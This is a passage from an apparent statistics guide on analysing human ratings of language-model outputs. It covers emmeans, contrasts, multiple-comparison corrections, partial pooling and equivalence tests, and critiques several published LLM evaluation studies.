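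Separate means for each dataset are informative only if the model includes the interaction. Without it, the model estimates a single gap, averaged across datasets, and emmeans prints that same difference for each one. Asking for equal weights afterwards can't undo this averaging. Therneau notes that in an ordinary regression, the weight of each group (here, each dataset) in that average is proportional to 1/(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group's numbers of observations for the two conditions. If both systems in the second example had 80 ratings on easy items and 20 on hard ones, the weights would be 40 and 10, and the model without an interaction would put A ahead by 0.36 on both datasets, although B is better on hard items.

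### Contrasts

A *contrast* is a weighted sum of means whose weights add to zero. The weights 1 and −1 give the difference between two systems. To compare a human writer with the average of two prompts for a language model, the weights are 1, −½ and −½. If their EMMs are 4.3, 3.8 and 3.6, the contrast is 4.3 − 3.7 = 0.6. A planned contrast like this compares the human writer with the model in a single test, instead of two that might disagree.

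In emmeans, `pairs()` compares every pair of systems and adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons, while `contrast()` accepts any set of weights. The standard error of a contrast uses the same formula as that of an EMM, with the contrast's weights in place of *c*.

An interaction between two systems and two datasets is also a contrast. In the second example it is (4.5 − 3.9) − (2.9 − 3.5) = 1.2, the amount by which A's lead changes between the datasets. If the four cell means were independent and each had a standard error of 0.1, the difference between the systems' EMMs would have a standard error of 0.1, but the interaction would have a standard error of 0.2. A study that can just detect an average lead of 0.3 can therefore detect a change in that lead only if the change is at least about 0.6. A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that the gap is the same everywhere, so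 the means for each dataset are worth reporting even when the interaction is not significant.

### Overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Two systems can differ significantly even when the 95% confidence intervals of their means overlap. Papers often plot these intervals, and readers tend to take overlap as a sign that the systems do not differ. The emmeans documentation warns against ever comparing EMMs this way. In the earlier example with 100 independent ratings per system, a lead of 0.3 points was significant, but if the means were 3.8 and 3.5, their intervals would overlap, at 3.60 to 4.00 and 3.30 to 3.70. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two standard errors, which overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

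The overlap is even more misleading when the same raters judge both systems, because the raters' strictness adds uncertainty to each mean but cancels out of the difference. An emmeans example shows this with a field trial of three oat varieties grown in the same blocks of land. The standard error was about 7.5 for each variety's mean yield but about 6.6 for the difference between two varieties, compared with the 10.6 expected if the means were independent.

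For the Bangla emoji ratings, the variances given earlier imply a standard error of about 0.46 for one system's mean among raters in general and 0.22 for the difference between two systems. With only three raters, the interval for a single mean would extend more than 1.5 points on either side. The intervals for two systems 0.6 points apart would overlap almost entirely, but the 95% interval for their difference, calculated with the compact model, would run from 0.14 to 1.06.

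Intervals that don't overlap don't prove a significant difference either, since the difference may have fewer degrees of freedom than the means, or may be one of many comparisons that need a correction. emmeans can plot the means with arrows whose overlap does correspond to the test, but a table of the differences with their intervals is easier to read and shows how large the differences are.

### Predictors held at their mean

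Some models include a *covariate*, a numerical predictor such as the length of the source article. By default, emmeans predicts every system's rating at the covariate's mean, which helps if one system received longer articles than another. Papers often call these predictions adjusted means.

Adjusting for output length is different, because the system determines it. Suppose A's summaries average 150 words and are rated 4.1 on average, while B's average 90 words and are rated 3.7, and each extra word adds 0.01 points to the rating. At the overall mean of 120 words, A's adjusted mean is 3.8 and B's is 4.0. A reader choosing between the systems as they are needs the unadjusted figures, since A will go on writing long summaries. The adjusted figures estimate how raters would score the systems if both wrote 120 words, and they rely on the model's assumption about how length affects ratings.

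emmeans illustrates the problem with an experiment in which some people saw a negative news story about Latinos before deciding whether to send a message to Congress about immigration. The researchers measured their emotions after the story. Holding emotion at its mean made the story appear to have opposite effects on men and women, but the reversal disappeared when the predictions let emotion depend on the story.

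The default settings can also produce impossible or unintended combinations. If a model includes a covariate and its square as separate variables, emmeans sets each to its own mean, although the mean of the squares is not the square of the mean. In a fuel-economy example, this changed the estimate for four-cylinder cars from 19.3 to 20.8 miles per gallon. Writing the square inside the model formula, as `I(length^2)`, prevents the error. emmeans also treats a covariate with only two values as a factor, so if a panel has ten experts, coded 1, and 90 crowdworkers, coded 0, equal weights give the experts half of the total weight.

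### The scale of the average

With an ordinal model, the analyst also has to choose a scale for the means. emmeans illustrates the options with wine data in which nine judges rated bitterness from 1 to 5. On the latent scale, the means were −0.88 for the cold condition and 0.60 for the warm one, but these values are hard to interpret by themselves. The same model gave average ratings of 2.35 for cold and 3.37 for warm, and the probability of a rating of at least 4 was 7% for cold and 41% for warm.

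Averaging on the latent scale and converting the result is not the same as converting first and then averaging. In the earlier example of a ceiling effect, the latent means for system A were 0.5 on meeting transcripts and 2.0 on news, while B's were 0 and 1.5:

| Method | A's share of 5s | B's share of 5s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the latent means, then convert | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
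| Convert for each dataset, then average | 43% | 28% | 14 points |

The first row describes a text of intermediate difficulty that belongs to neither dataset. The second row gives the share of 5s that an equal mix of the two kinds of text would receive.

The same problem arises with covariates. In a trial of pain treatments, the model predicted a 20% probability of pain for one drug and 86% for the placebo when emmeans held the covariates at their means. Predicting the outcome for every patient under each treatment and averaging the probabilities gave 28% and 75%, so the drug's apparent benefit fell from 66 percentage points to 47. The `counterfactuals` option in emmeans does this calculation.

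On the response scale, the choice of weights can change the difference between two means even when the model has no interaction. Therneau also modelled the logarithm of the expected number of flaws in the soldering data. The difference between two kinds of opening was 9.3 flaws with the observed mix of conditions and 10.4 with equal weights.

### Averaging over raters

In a linear model, random effects have a mean of zero, so leaving them out of the predictions does not change a system's mean. In an ordinal or logistic model, predictions for a typical rater differ from predictions averaged over raters, and the gap between systems can differ too. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 1 on the latent scale, averaging over raters lowers A's share of 5s on news from 69% to 64% but leaves B's at 50%, so the gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 14.

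The R package marginaleffects can also do these calculations in place of emmeans. According to the guide *mixed models*, marginaleffects typically averages over the random effects, whereas emmeans gives predictions conditional on them, so the two packages can produce different EMMs from the same model. A paper that reports probabilities should therefore name the package it used.

### Missing cells

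Suppose the first example had a third system, C, with a mean of 4.1 on easy items and no ratings on hard ones. A model with an interaction cannot estimate C's score on hard items, so emmeans reports C's EMM as missing or non-estimable. In the nutrition study, this happened for Hispanic mothers because the data included none in three of the four age groups.

Changing the weights can hide the missing combination. With `cells` or `flat` weights, the software skips it and reports C's mean as 4.1. C then looks better than A and B, whose equally weighted means are 3.6 and 3.8, although it scored lowest on the only dataset all three share. Averaging predictions from R's `predict` function by hand is also risky because, as Therneau points out, the function returns a number even for the empty combination, which the model can't estimate, and gives only a general warning.

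Removing the interaction makes C's mean estimable. The model then assumes that hard items lower C's score by 1.2 points, as they do for A and B, which gives C 2.9 on hard items and an EMM of 3.5. This ranks C last, but nobody has tested whether hard items lower its score more or less than they lower the others'. Unless the researchers can collect the missing ratings, the safest comparison uses only the easy items, where B scores 4.4, A 4.2 and C 4.1.

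## Pairwise tests and correction for multiple comparisons

After estimating a mean for each system, researchers usually test every pair of systems for a difference. Three systems make three pairs, and eight make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. If raters score the eight systems on five criteria, the study has 140 tests.

Suppose all eight systems are equally good. Each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the 28 pairwise tests produce 1.4 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. Statisticians call this probability the *family-wise error rate*, and the *family* is the set of tests it covers.

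Pairwise tests are not independent, because they share systems. If one of eight systems happens to receive generous ratings, it gains in all seven of its comparisons. Two differences that involve the same system, such as A − B and A − C, have a correlation of 0.5 when the means are independent and equally precise. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and more studies have none than if the tests were independent. For eight equal systems and a large panel, the family-wise error rate is about 51%, compared with 76% for independent tests, although the average number of false positives is still 1.4.

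### Four corrections

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Four systems make six pairs, so a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. Equivalently, the analyst multiplies each p-value by six, caps the result at 1 and reports it as an *adjusted p-value*. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on one another, because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

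For six tests, Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It controls the same error rate as Bonferroni.

Tukey's method compares all pairs of means. It calculates how far apart the highest and lowest averages would fall by chance if all the systems were equal, and applies that cut-off to every pair. With eight systems and a large panel, two systems must differ by 3.03 standard errors to be significantly different, compared with 3.12 for Bonferroni and 1.96 without correction. Tukey's cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's because it accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share a system.

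The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the *k*th smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

The table applies three of these procedures to six invented p-values:

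| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If these p-values came from comparing all pairs of four systems rated by a large panel, two differences would be significant under Tukey's method, because its cut-off would correspond to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.010.

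Holm's cut-offs are never stricter than Bonferroni's, so Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. It still keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below 0.05. Suppose four of the six null hypotheses are true. Before Holm rejects any of these four, it can have rejected at most the two false ones. At least four hypotheses then remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/4. The probability that any of the four true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 4 × 0.05/4 = 0.05. There is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for tests, though unlike Holm it has simple matching confidence intervals.

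Benjamini-Hochberg finds more differences because it allows some of them to be false positives. This suits a researcher screening 50 prompts to choose ten for a larger study, where a few mistakes do little harm. It suits a paper's main claim less well, because it limits the average share of false positives among the differences found, not the chance that any particular one is false.

Adding a bad system can also make other comparisons significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Suppose the three pairs among three good systems have p-values of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, none of which is significant after correction. Researchers then add a baseline that loses to all three systems, with p-values below 0.001. The p-value of 0.03 is now the fourth smallest of six, with a cut-off of 0.033, so it becomes significant although nothing about the two systems being compared has changed. Under Holm, its cut-off is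 0.0167 with or without the baseline.

The procedure's usual guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent, an assumption that pairwise comparisons don't strictly satisfy. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but only one difference in the table would be significant under it.

### Choosing the family

A family should include every test that could have produced the study's conclusion by chance. If any of eight systems could have been declared the winner, that means all 28 pairs. If the study asks only whether seven new systems differ from an existing baseline, the family has seven tests, and *Dunnett's* method gives a lower cut-off than Tukey's. A narrower question can save a lot of ratings:

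| Family for eight systems | Tests | Correction | Cut-off in standard errors | Raters needed relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned comparison | 1 | None | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| Each system against a baseline | 7 | Dunnett | 2.61 | 1.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | Tukey | 3.03 | 1.9 |
| All pairs on five criteria | 140 | Bonferroni | 3.57 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes a large panel, 80% power and an error that comes mainly from differences between raters.

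For a few contrasts planned before the researchers see the results, such as a human writer against the average of two prompts, BYU-Idaho's *Multiple Comparison* recommends Bonferroni, though Holm would be at least as powerful. Someone who looks at eight means and then tests only the highest against the lowest has in effect searched all 28 pairs, even if they report a single test. For contrasts found by exploring the data, the same guide recommends Scheffé's method, which covers every possible contrast. Its cut-off for eight systems and a large panel is 3.75 standard errors.

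With several criteria, the right family of tests depends on the claim. Claiming that A beats B on at least one of five criteria requires a correction for five tests, since any of them could have supported the claim, but claiming that A beats B on all five requires none, because a single false positive isn't enough to support it. If fluency and coherence are separate research questions and the paper reports both in full, each can reasonably be its own family. MPOG (2025), a research group that studies anaesthesia and surgery, suggests choosing one primary outcome or a global measure instead of adjusting the p-values. Researchers studying generated text could do the same by naming overall quality as their main criterion in advance.

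Software will choose a family if the analyst does not. In R, emmeans applies Tukey's correction to pairwise comparisons, but it treats each group as a separate family when the formula contains a vertical bar:

```r
emm <- emmeans(model, ~ system | dataset)
pairs(emm)                                    # Tukey within each dataset
test(pairs(emm), by = NULL, adjust = "holm")  # all datasets as one family
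contrast(emm, "trt.vs.ctrl", ref = 1)         # each system against the first
```

If each dataset has only two systems, emmeans makes no adjustment. With five datasets and two systems that are equally good, the probability of at least one false positive could be about 23%. The option `cross.adjust` adds a correction across groups. In an emmeans example about yarn breaking on looms, one comparison of thread tensions has a p-value of 0.17 when each of the two kinds of wool is treated as its own family. The p-value rises to 0.34 with an extra Bonferroni correction for the two wools, and to 0.44 when Bonferroni is applied to all six comparisons together.

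### An omnibus test need not come first

Many papers begin with an *omnibus test*, such as the F-test in an analysis of variance, which checks for any difference among the systems. They compare pairs only if this test is significant. Of the methods in *A4. Multiplicity Adjustments*, a course page on emmeans, only Fisher's least significant difference requires this step, because it tests the pairs without correction and relies on the omnibus test for protection. Bonferroni, Holm and Tukey control the family-wise error rate without an omnibus test.

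Fisher's protection fails when one system is clearly different from the rest. Suppose one of eight systems is much worse than the other seven, which are equal. The omnibus test will almost certainly be significant, and the 21 uncorrected comparisons among the seven equal systems then have about a 44% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Requiring a significant omnibus test before using Tukey's method can also hide a real difference. Suppose six of eight systems score exactly average, and the other two score equally far above and below average, 3.2 standard errors apart. Tukey's method detects the difference between those two, but the omnibus p-value is 0.18 because the six average systems dilute it. An omnibus test can also be significant when no pair is, a case covered in the emmeans FAQ. If four systems score slightly above average and four slightly below, with a gap of 2.1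 standard errors between the groups, the omnibus p-value is 0.014 but no pair passes Tukey's cut-off, so there is evidence that the systems differ but it is unclear which pairs differ.

### The case against routine correction

Some researchers reject routine correction. The best-known objection comes from Rothman (1990), who points out in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that reducing false positives means missing more real differences. A study with 80% power for one comparison has only 41% power for the same comparison after Tukey's correction for eight systems.

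Rothman also objects that correction presupposes a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. In Rothman's view, science assumes that nature follows regular laws. The argument has some merit for generated text, since two different language models are very unlikely to be exactly equal in quality. But a study can still get the direction of a small difference wrong, and testing many pairs makes at least one such error more likely.

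Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that the adjustment makes the interpretation of one result depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Testing C as well does not weaken the evidence that A is better than B. Perneger recommends that researchers describe which tests they performed and why.

Frane replies that the critics misdescribe what correction does. He points out that Bonferroni gives a result for each hypothesis, so Perneger's comparison to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal describes an omnibus test instead. Bonferroni also limits the family-wise error rate when some systems really do differ, not only when every null hypothesis is true. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) argues, contrary to Rothman, that medical researchers use these procedures too little.

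Perneger's point about A and B holds for a comparison that the researchers planned and would have reported whatever the result, but not for one they picked out of 28 because it looked impressive. Selecting a comparison this way makes a large chance difference more likely to appear in the abstract, and correction allows for that. Correction is much less necessary in a paper that reports all 28 differences with uncorrected intervals, labels them exploratory and declares no winner.

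### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima proposed a different remedy in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). A multilevel model can treat the systems as a sample and pull their means towards one another, as it does for raters, instead of raising the cut-off. In a balanced study, pulling the means together multiplies each difference between them by the generalizability coefficient.

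When the systems differ widely compared with the error, the coefficient is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. When the observed differences could easily be noise, they shrink a lot. With the 0.336 that Sadab and Sakhawat report for the Bangla emoji ratings, Gemma-3-27B's lead over Grok-4-Fast would fall from 0.34 points to 0.11, with a 95% interval of about −0.13 to 0.36 if the variances were known. (The unbiased estimates, which put the variance between systems at zero, would remove the lead completely.)

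The strictness of partial pooling thus depends on the data. With a coefficient of 0.9, an interval excludes zero once the original difference exceeds about 2.1 standard errors. With a coefficient of 0.336, the difference has to exceed 3.4 standard errors, which is stricter than Tukey's cut-off.

Partial pooling treats the systems as draws from one distribution. A handful of systems is too few to estimate that distribution's variance well, and a single very poor baseline can inflate the estimate so much that the differences between close competitors hardly shrink. A human writer may not belong in the same distribution as seven language models. Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee a family-wise error rate of 5%, so an analysis for a journal or regulator that requires this guarantee will still need a correction.

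Fitting a mixed-effects model is not enough to get this benefit, because the usual model treats raters and items as random but systems as fixed, so the system means do not shrink. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) partly overlook this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 programmers to judge whether short checks written by a language model correctly described what a piece of code did. Some checks came with comments, which were accurate, incomplete, too strict or wrong. One reason they give for not correcting their p-values is that they used only a few mixed-effects models, each of which estimates its effects jointly. But joint estimation does not shrink fixed effects or adjust for the number of comparisons among them.

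The omission matters for one of their results. Programmers were less accurate with incomplete comments than with accurate ones (p = 0.037), but a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons between flawed and accurate comments would raise the p-value to 0.11. The main finding, that programmers recognized 74% of correct checks but only 49% of incorrect ones (p < 0.001), would remain significant after any reasonable correction. Kaufman and colleagues label their other analyses exploratory and report every test they ran, much as Perneger recommends.

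### Corrections for small evaluations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared corrections in simulations and built the recommendations into a Python package called evalstats. Small evaluations can involve a surprising number of tests. Crossing eight models with five prompts gives 40 combinations and 780 pairs. The simulations covered three to 20 systems scored on the same items, with 500 simulated studies for each combination of settings. These are some of the results for 1-to-5 scores:

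| Correction | Family-wise error, 15 items | Family-wise error, 30 items | Family-wise error, 100 items | Power to single out the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 38.2% |
| Holm | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 1.8% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 40.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 44.4% |

Power here is the share of studies in which the best system differed significantly from every other, averaged over all sample sizes.

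*Shaffer's* procedure improves on Holm's by using the fact that if systems A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. With four systems, at most three of the six null hypotheses can be true once one is false, so the second-smallest p-value is compared with 0.05/3 instead of Holm's 0.05/5. The *Romano-Wolf* procedure estimates the dependence between tests from the data. It resamples the items many times, records the largest standardized difference between any two systems each time, and uses those values to set the cut-off. If the largest observed difference passes, the procedure removes it and repeats the comparison for the rest.

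Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure for 30 or more items. For fewer items, or when a paper has to report p-values from ordinary pairwise tests, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure. Shaffer's is also safer for yes-or-no scores if any system has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, because Romano-Wolf can then produce too many false positives.

The error rates for Benjamini-Hochberg look acceptable only because the simulations contained no true differences. Every significant result is then false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some systems really differ, the family-wise rate can rise well above 5%. Arawjo includes the method for reference only. Among the other methods, the best has about two percentage points more power than Bonferroni, far less than a study could gain by testing fewer pairs.

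For confidence intervals that hold for all pairs at once, Arawjo recommends the *Šidák* correction when there are fewer than 100 items. This correction sets the significance level for each of *m* intervals at 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*). In the simulations, Šidák intervals for 1-to-5 scores were about 9% narrower than Bonferroni intervals. The formulas can't account for most of that difference, since for 28 pairs the Šidák level is 0.00183 and the Bonferroni level is 0.00179.

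The recommended sample sizes refer to items, and the simulated data had one score per system per item and no raters. A study in which three people each judge 100 texts meets the threshold of 30 items, but resampling the texts doesn't show what a fourth person would prefer. The advice on 1-to-5 scores is based only on artificial data, because Arawjo found no large benchmark that used them. Researchers who collect ratings in separate blocks, each with its own raters and texts, can apply the advice to the block averages. Steen and Markert's 20 blocks would then count as 20 items, and the advice would be to use Shaffer's procedure. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

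### Correction cannot repair a wrong error term

Every correction takes the individual p-values as given. If they are too small because the test ignored raters' tastes, the adjusted values will be too small as well. The Bangla emoji ratings show how little correction then helps. Sadab and Sakhawat tested all 28 pairs of systems in two ways:

| Test | Significant pairs, uncorrected | Significant pairs after Holm |
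|---|---|---|
| Paired test over sentences | 19 | 13 |
| Raters as the unit | 0 | 0 |

All three raters agreed on the direction of the difference for only five of the 28 pairs, fewer than the average of seven expected if each rater had tossed a coin. The 13 pairs that remained significant after the Holm correction may therefore not be especially trustworthy.

The standard error of a difference between two systems is 0.038 points when the residual is the error term and 0.22 points, or 5.6 times as large, when the system-by-rater interaction is. A correction for 28 tests raises the cut-off from 1.96 to at most about 3.1 standard errors, which is not enough to compensate for using the smaller standard error. For two equally good systems rated by such a panel, Bonferroni would reduce the probability of a false positive only from 73% to 58%. Reducing it to 5% would require a cut-off of 11 times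 the smaller standard error.

The zeros in the second row are weak evidence too. With only two degrees of freedom, Holm's correction raises the cut-off for the smallest of the 28 p-values from 4.30 standard errors to 23.6. The compact mixed-effects model, with 14 degrees of freedom, has a much lower Tukey cut-off of 3.53 standard errors, but the interval would still extend about 0.76 points either side of each difference. After correction for 28 comparisons, this panel could detect only very large differences on a five-point scale.

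### An adjusted p-value of 1.0 does not mean equal

Correction often produces p-values of exactly 1, which readers can mistake for proof that two systems are the same. Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) shows the uncapped values in a table of ten tests, where a p-value of 0.908 becomes 9.08.

Park, Yu and Kim (2026) report such a value and interpret it correctly in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*. They tested whether instructions about length, rhythm and line endings could make GPT-5.2's Korean poems read more like human ones. Five native speakers who had specialized in Korean literature each ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set had one poem by a person, one by the model with the usual prompt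 and one by the model with the extra instructions. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so a poem type could get at most 80 points from each evaluator. On average, evaluators gave 48.8 points to the human poems, 45.0 to the model's poems with the extra instructions and 26.2 to those with the usual prompt.

Human and guided poems both scored significantly higher than unguided ones. The comparison between human and guided poems had an adjusted p-value of 1.0. With three comparisons, this means only that the uncorrected p-value was at least one third. Park and colleagues write that the result "does not establish equivalence" and claim only that the instructions narrowed the gap.

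The evaluators' individual totals support this caution. Four of the five evaluators gave the human poems higher totals than the guided ones, by 4, 6, 4 and 8 points, and the other gave them a total 3 points lower. The published test used the sets of poems as its unit and held the evaluators fixed. A paired t-test on the five differences, which generalizes to similar evaluators judging the same poems, gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.11, which is also not significant but is far below 1.0.

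To show that two systems are practically the same, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to see whether they can reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. At the 5% level, both tests are significant when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

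For the Korean poems, the average lead is 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.85. With four degrees of freedom, the 90% interval runs from −0.15 to 7.75:

| Margin | Meaning | p-value for equivalence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | One place in the ranking for every ten sets | 0.46 | Not shown |
| 8 points | One place in the ranking for every five sets | 0.04 | Equivalent |

Many readers would find a margin of eight points too generous, because it is more than a third of the 22.6-point gap between the human and unguided poems. Researchers who chose the margin after seeing the interval could declare almost any pair equivalent, so they have to set it in advance.

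In emmeans, the `delta` argument sets the equivalence margin. For example, `test(pairs(emm), delta = 0.3, adjust = "none")` tests for equivalence within 0.3 rating points. Correction for multiple comparisons is needed to claim that at least one of several pairs is equivalent, but not to claim that all of them are. The difference test and the equivalence test can both be inconclusive. In an emmeans example on pigs' diets, soy and skimmed milk did not differ significantly after Tukey's correction (p = 0.11), but the equivalence test was not significant at the 5% level either (p = 0.057).

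## How to check a published analysis

Readers can check most published comparisons by asking who rated which texts, which random effects the researchers fit, how they treated the scale, which comparisons they planned, and what claim those answers support. The answers are quite different across the four studies below.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 with comments from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six criteria. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), diabetes specialists rated answers to patients' questions about glucose readings. Specialists wrote half the answers, and GPT-5.1, which received excerpts from medical guidelines, wrote the other half.

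*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that scores an essay against a rubric, explains the scores and suggests edits. Participants revised essays with this tool or with one of two simpler kinds of AI feedback. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to name over 33,000 concepts found in a large collection of text. People then rated how well some of these names, and names written by other people, fitted lists of words typical of each concept.

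| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Random effects | Treatment of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 161 people in advice-giving jobs | 200 replies to 50 posts | Post | Linear |
| Guo and colleagues | 6 diabetes specialists | 288 answers about 12 cases | Case, rater | Linear, mean of six criteria |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 192 essays by 48 participants | Participant, task | Linear |
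| Madsen and colleagues | 8 people | Names for 34 concepts | Rater, concept, name, scoring occasion | Ordinal, with a linear check |

### Raters, texts and authors

The advice study had 161 raters, so no single person's taste can decide the result. Each rater scored all four replies to two posts, so the replies can be compared within raters. The raters were teachers, therapists, trainers and people in human resources. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but acknowledge that the word may not strictly apply. The study therefore measures what people in such jobs think of advice on self-discipline.

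In the diabetes study, the six specialists who wrote the human answers are a sample too. Each wrote 24 answers, and the same six rated the answers, though never their own. A claim about clinicians in general has to hold for other writers as well as other raters. Guo and colleagues plot the scores separately for each writer, and GPT-5.1 scored higher than all six. If clinicians were as likely to score above the model as below it, six results in the same direction would occur only 3% of the time (2/2⁶). The six comparisons share raters, so they aren't fully independent, but they are better evidence about other clinicians than a tiny p-value from 864 ratings.

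Madsen and colleagues drew 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest, and collected ratings of names for 34 of them. Science makes up 38% of the full library but only 10% of the 100 concepts, so an average over the 34 rated concepts probably gives science too little weight to describe the whole library.

### Which variation the model includes

The advice study's model has a random intercept for post but none for rater, although each rater scored eight replies. In this design, ignoring differences in raters' strictness makes the error term too large, while ignoring differences in their taste makes it too small. With two posts per rater, these errors cancel if strictness and taste vary equally. In the Bangla emoji ratings, strictness varied about eight times as much as taste. If the advice study's raters are similar, leaving them out of the model made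 the test slightly too cautious.

The missing term for the individual reply is more serious. About six people rated each reply, so one unusually good Reddit comment raised about six of Reddit's ratings. If ratings of the same reply had a correlation of 0.2 after allowing for the post, the standard error would need to be about 1.4 times as large for that reason alone. Adding `(1 | post:source)` to the model would have accounted for this correlation.

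Guo and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model with crossed random intercepts for case and rater, but no random slopes and no terms for answers or their authors. They report that GPT-5.1 led by 0.78 points, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.87. The published standard deviations give a margin of about 0.10 on either side if all 864 ratings are treated as independent, and the reported margin is 0.09. The model therefore added no uncertainty for having only six raters.

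If GPT-5.1's lead varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, as the gap between two systems did in the Bangla ratings, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.2. The lead would lose significance only if that standard deviation reached about three quarters of a point, nearly as large as the lead itself. Similar raters would probably also score GPT-5.1 higher, but the published interval is far too narrow.

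The concept study has the most complete statistical model of the four. Its intercept for each name prevents several ratings of one excellent name from counting as separate evidence. The statistical model still lacks a term for each rater's preference between the language model's names and people's names. Eight raters who happened to like the language model's phrasing could make its names look better than they would to other people.

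In the essay study, Bai and colleagues were right to include participant as a random effect, because each person revised two essays with the feedback. Each participant used only one kind of feedback, so the model could not estimate a participant slope for feedback type. The essays covered two topics, part-time jobs for students and a restaurant smoking ban, which are too few to support a claim about essays in general, whatever random effect the model has for task.

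### The scale

In the diabetes study, the mean of six 5-point ratings can take 25 values, so a linear model is easier to defend than it would be for a single rating. A ceiling effect is also unlikely to have created GPT-5.1's lead. Its median score was 4.5 out of 5, and the lack of room for higher scores would tend to shrink the gap.

However, the mean combines very different criteria. GPT-5.1 led by 1.06 points on empathy and 0.56 on clinical accuracy. Raters agreed least about accuracy, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.09 for single ratings, compared with 0.32 for empathy. A hospital that cares mainly about accuracy should look at the accuracy result separately.

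Madsen and colleagues fitted a Bayesian ordinal model and found that the odds of a higher rating were 2.38 times as large for the language model's names as for people's names. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 1.23 to 4.01. They also report that 79% of ratings for the model's names were 4 or 5, compared with 63% for people's names. Readers can check the odds ratio against these shares. A share of 63% means odds of 1.70, and multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 4.05, or a share of 80%, close to the reported 79%. An odds ratio of 2.38 therefore means here that the model's names were about 1.25 times as likely to get a high rating.

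A linear model of the same ratings gave a lead of 0.47 points, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.65. The ordinal estimate is in the same direction, but it is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, compared with about 5.0 for the linear one. Changing the scale rarely makes that much difference, so the two models may have had different random effects. Madsen and colleagues list the random effects only for the ordinal model, whose wider interval is safer to quote.

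### Comparisons and claims

Kumar and colleagues preregistered three contrasts between estimated marginal means: each language model against the top-rated Reddit comment, and GPT-4o against GPT-5. They ran these contrasts on six criteria, for a total of 18 tests. They left the p-values unadjusted, as they had announced, and called the tests exploratory. This is reasonable as long as the conclusions are equally tentative.

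They make a bolder claim in the abstract, that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, and suggest that progress on benchmarks does not necessarily improve advice. The main results section shows average ratings in a bar chart but gives no interval for the difference between the two models. When raters ranked the replies, the models did not differ significantly in overall effectiveness (p about 0.65) or long-term benefit (p about 0.08). The evidence that both models beat the Reddit comments is much stronger.

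A test's degrees of freedom often show which units it used. The methods section of the advice study describes paired t-tests of rankings by post. With 50 posts, such a test would have 49 degrees of freedom, but the results report 160, one less than the number of participants. The ranking tests therefore support conclusions about other raters, but only for these 50 posts.

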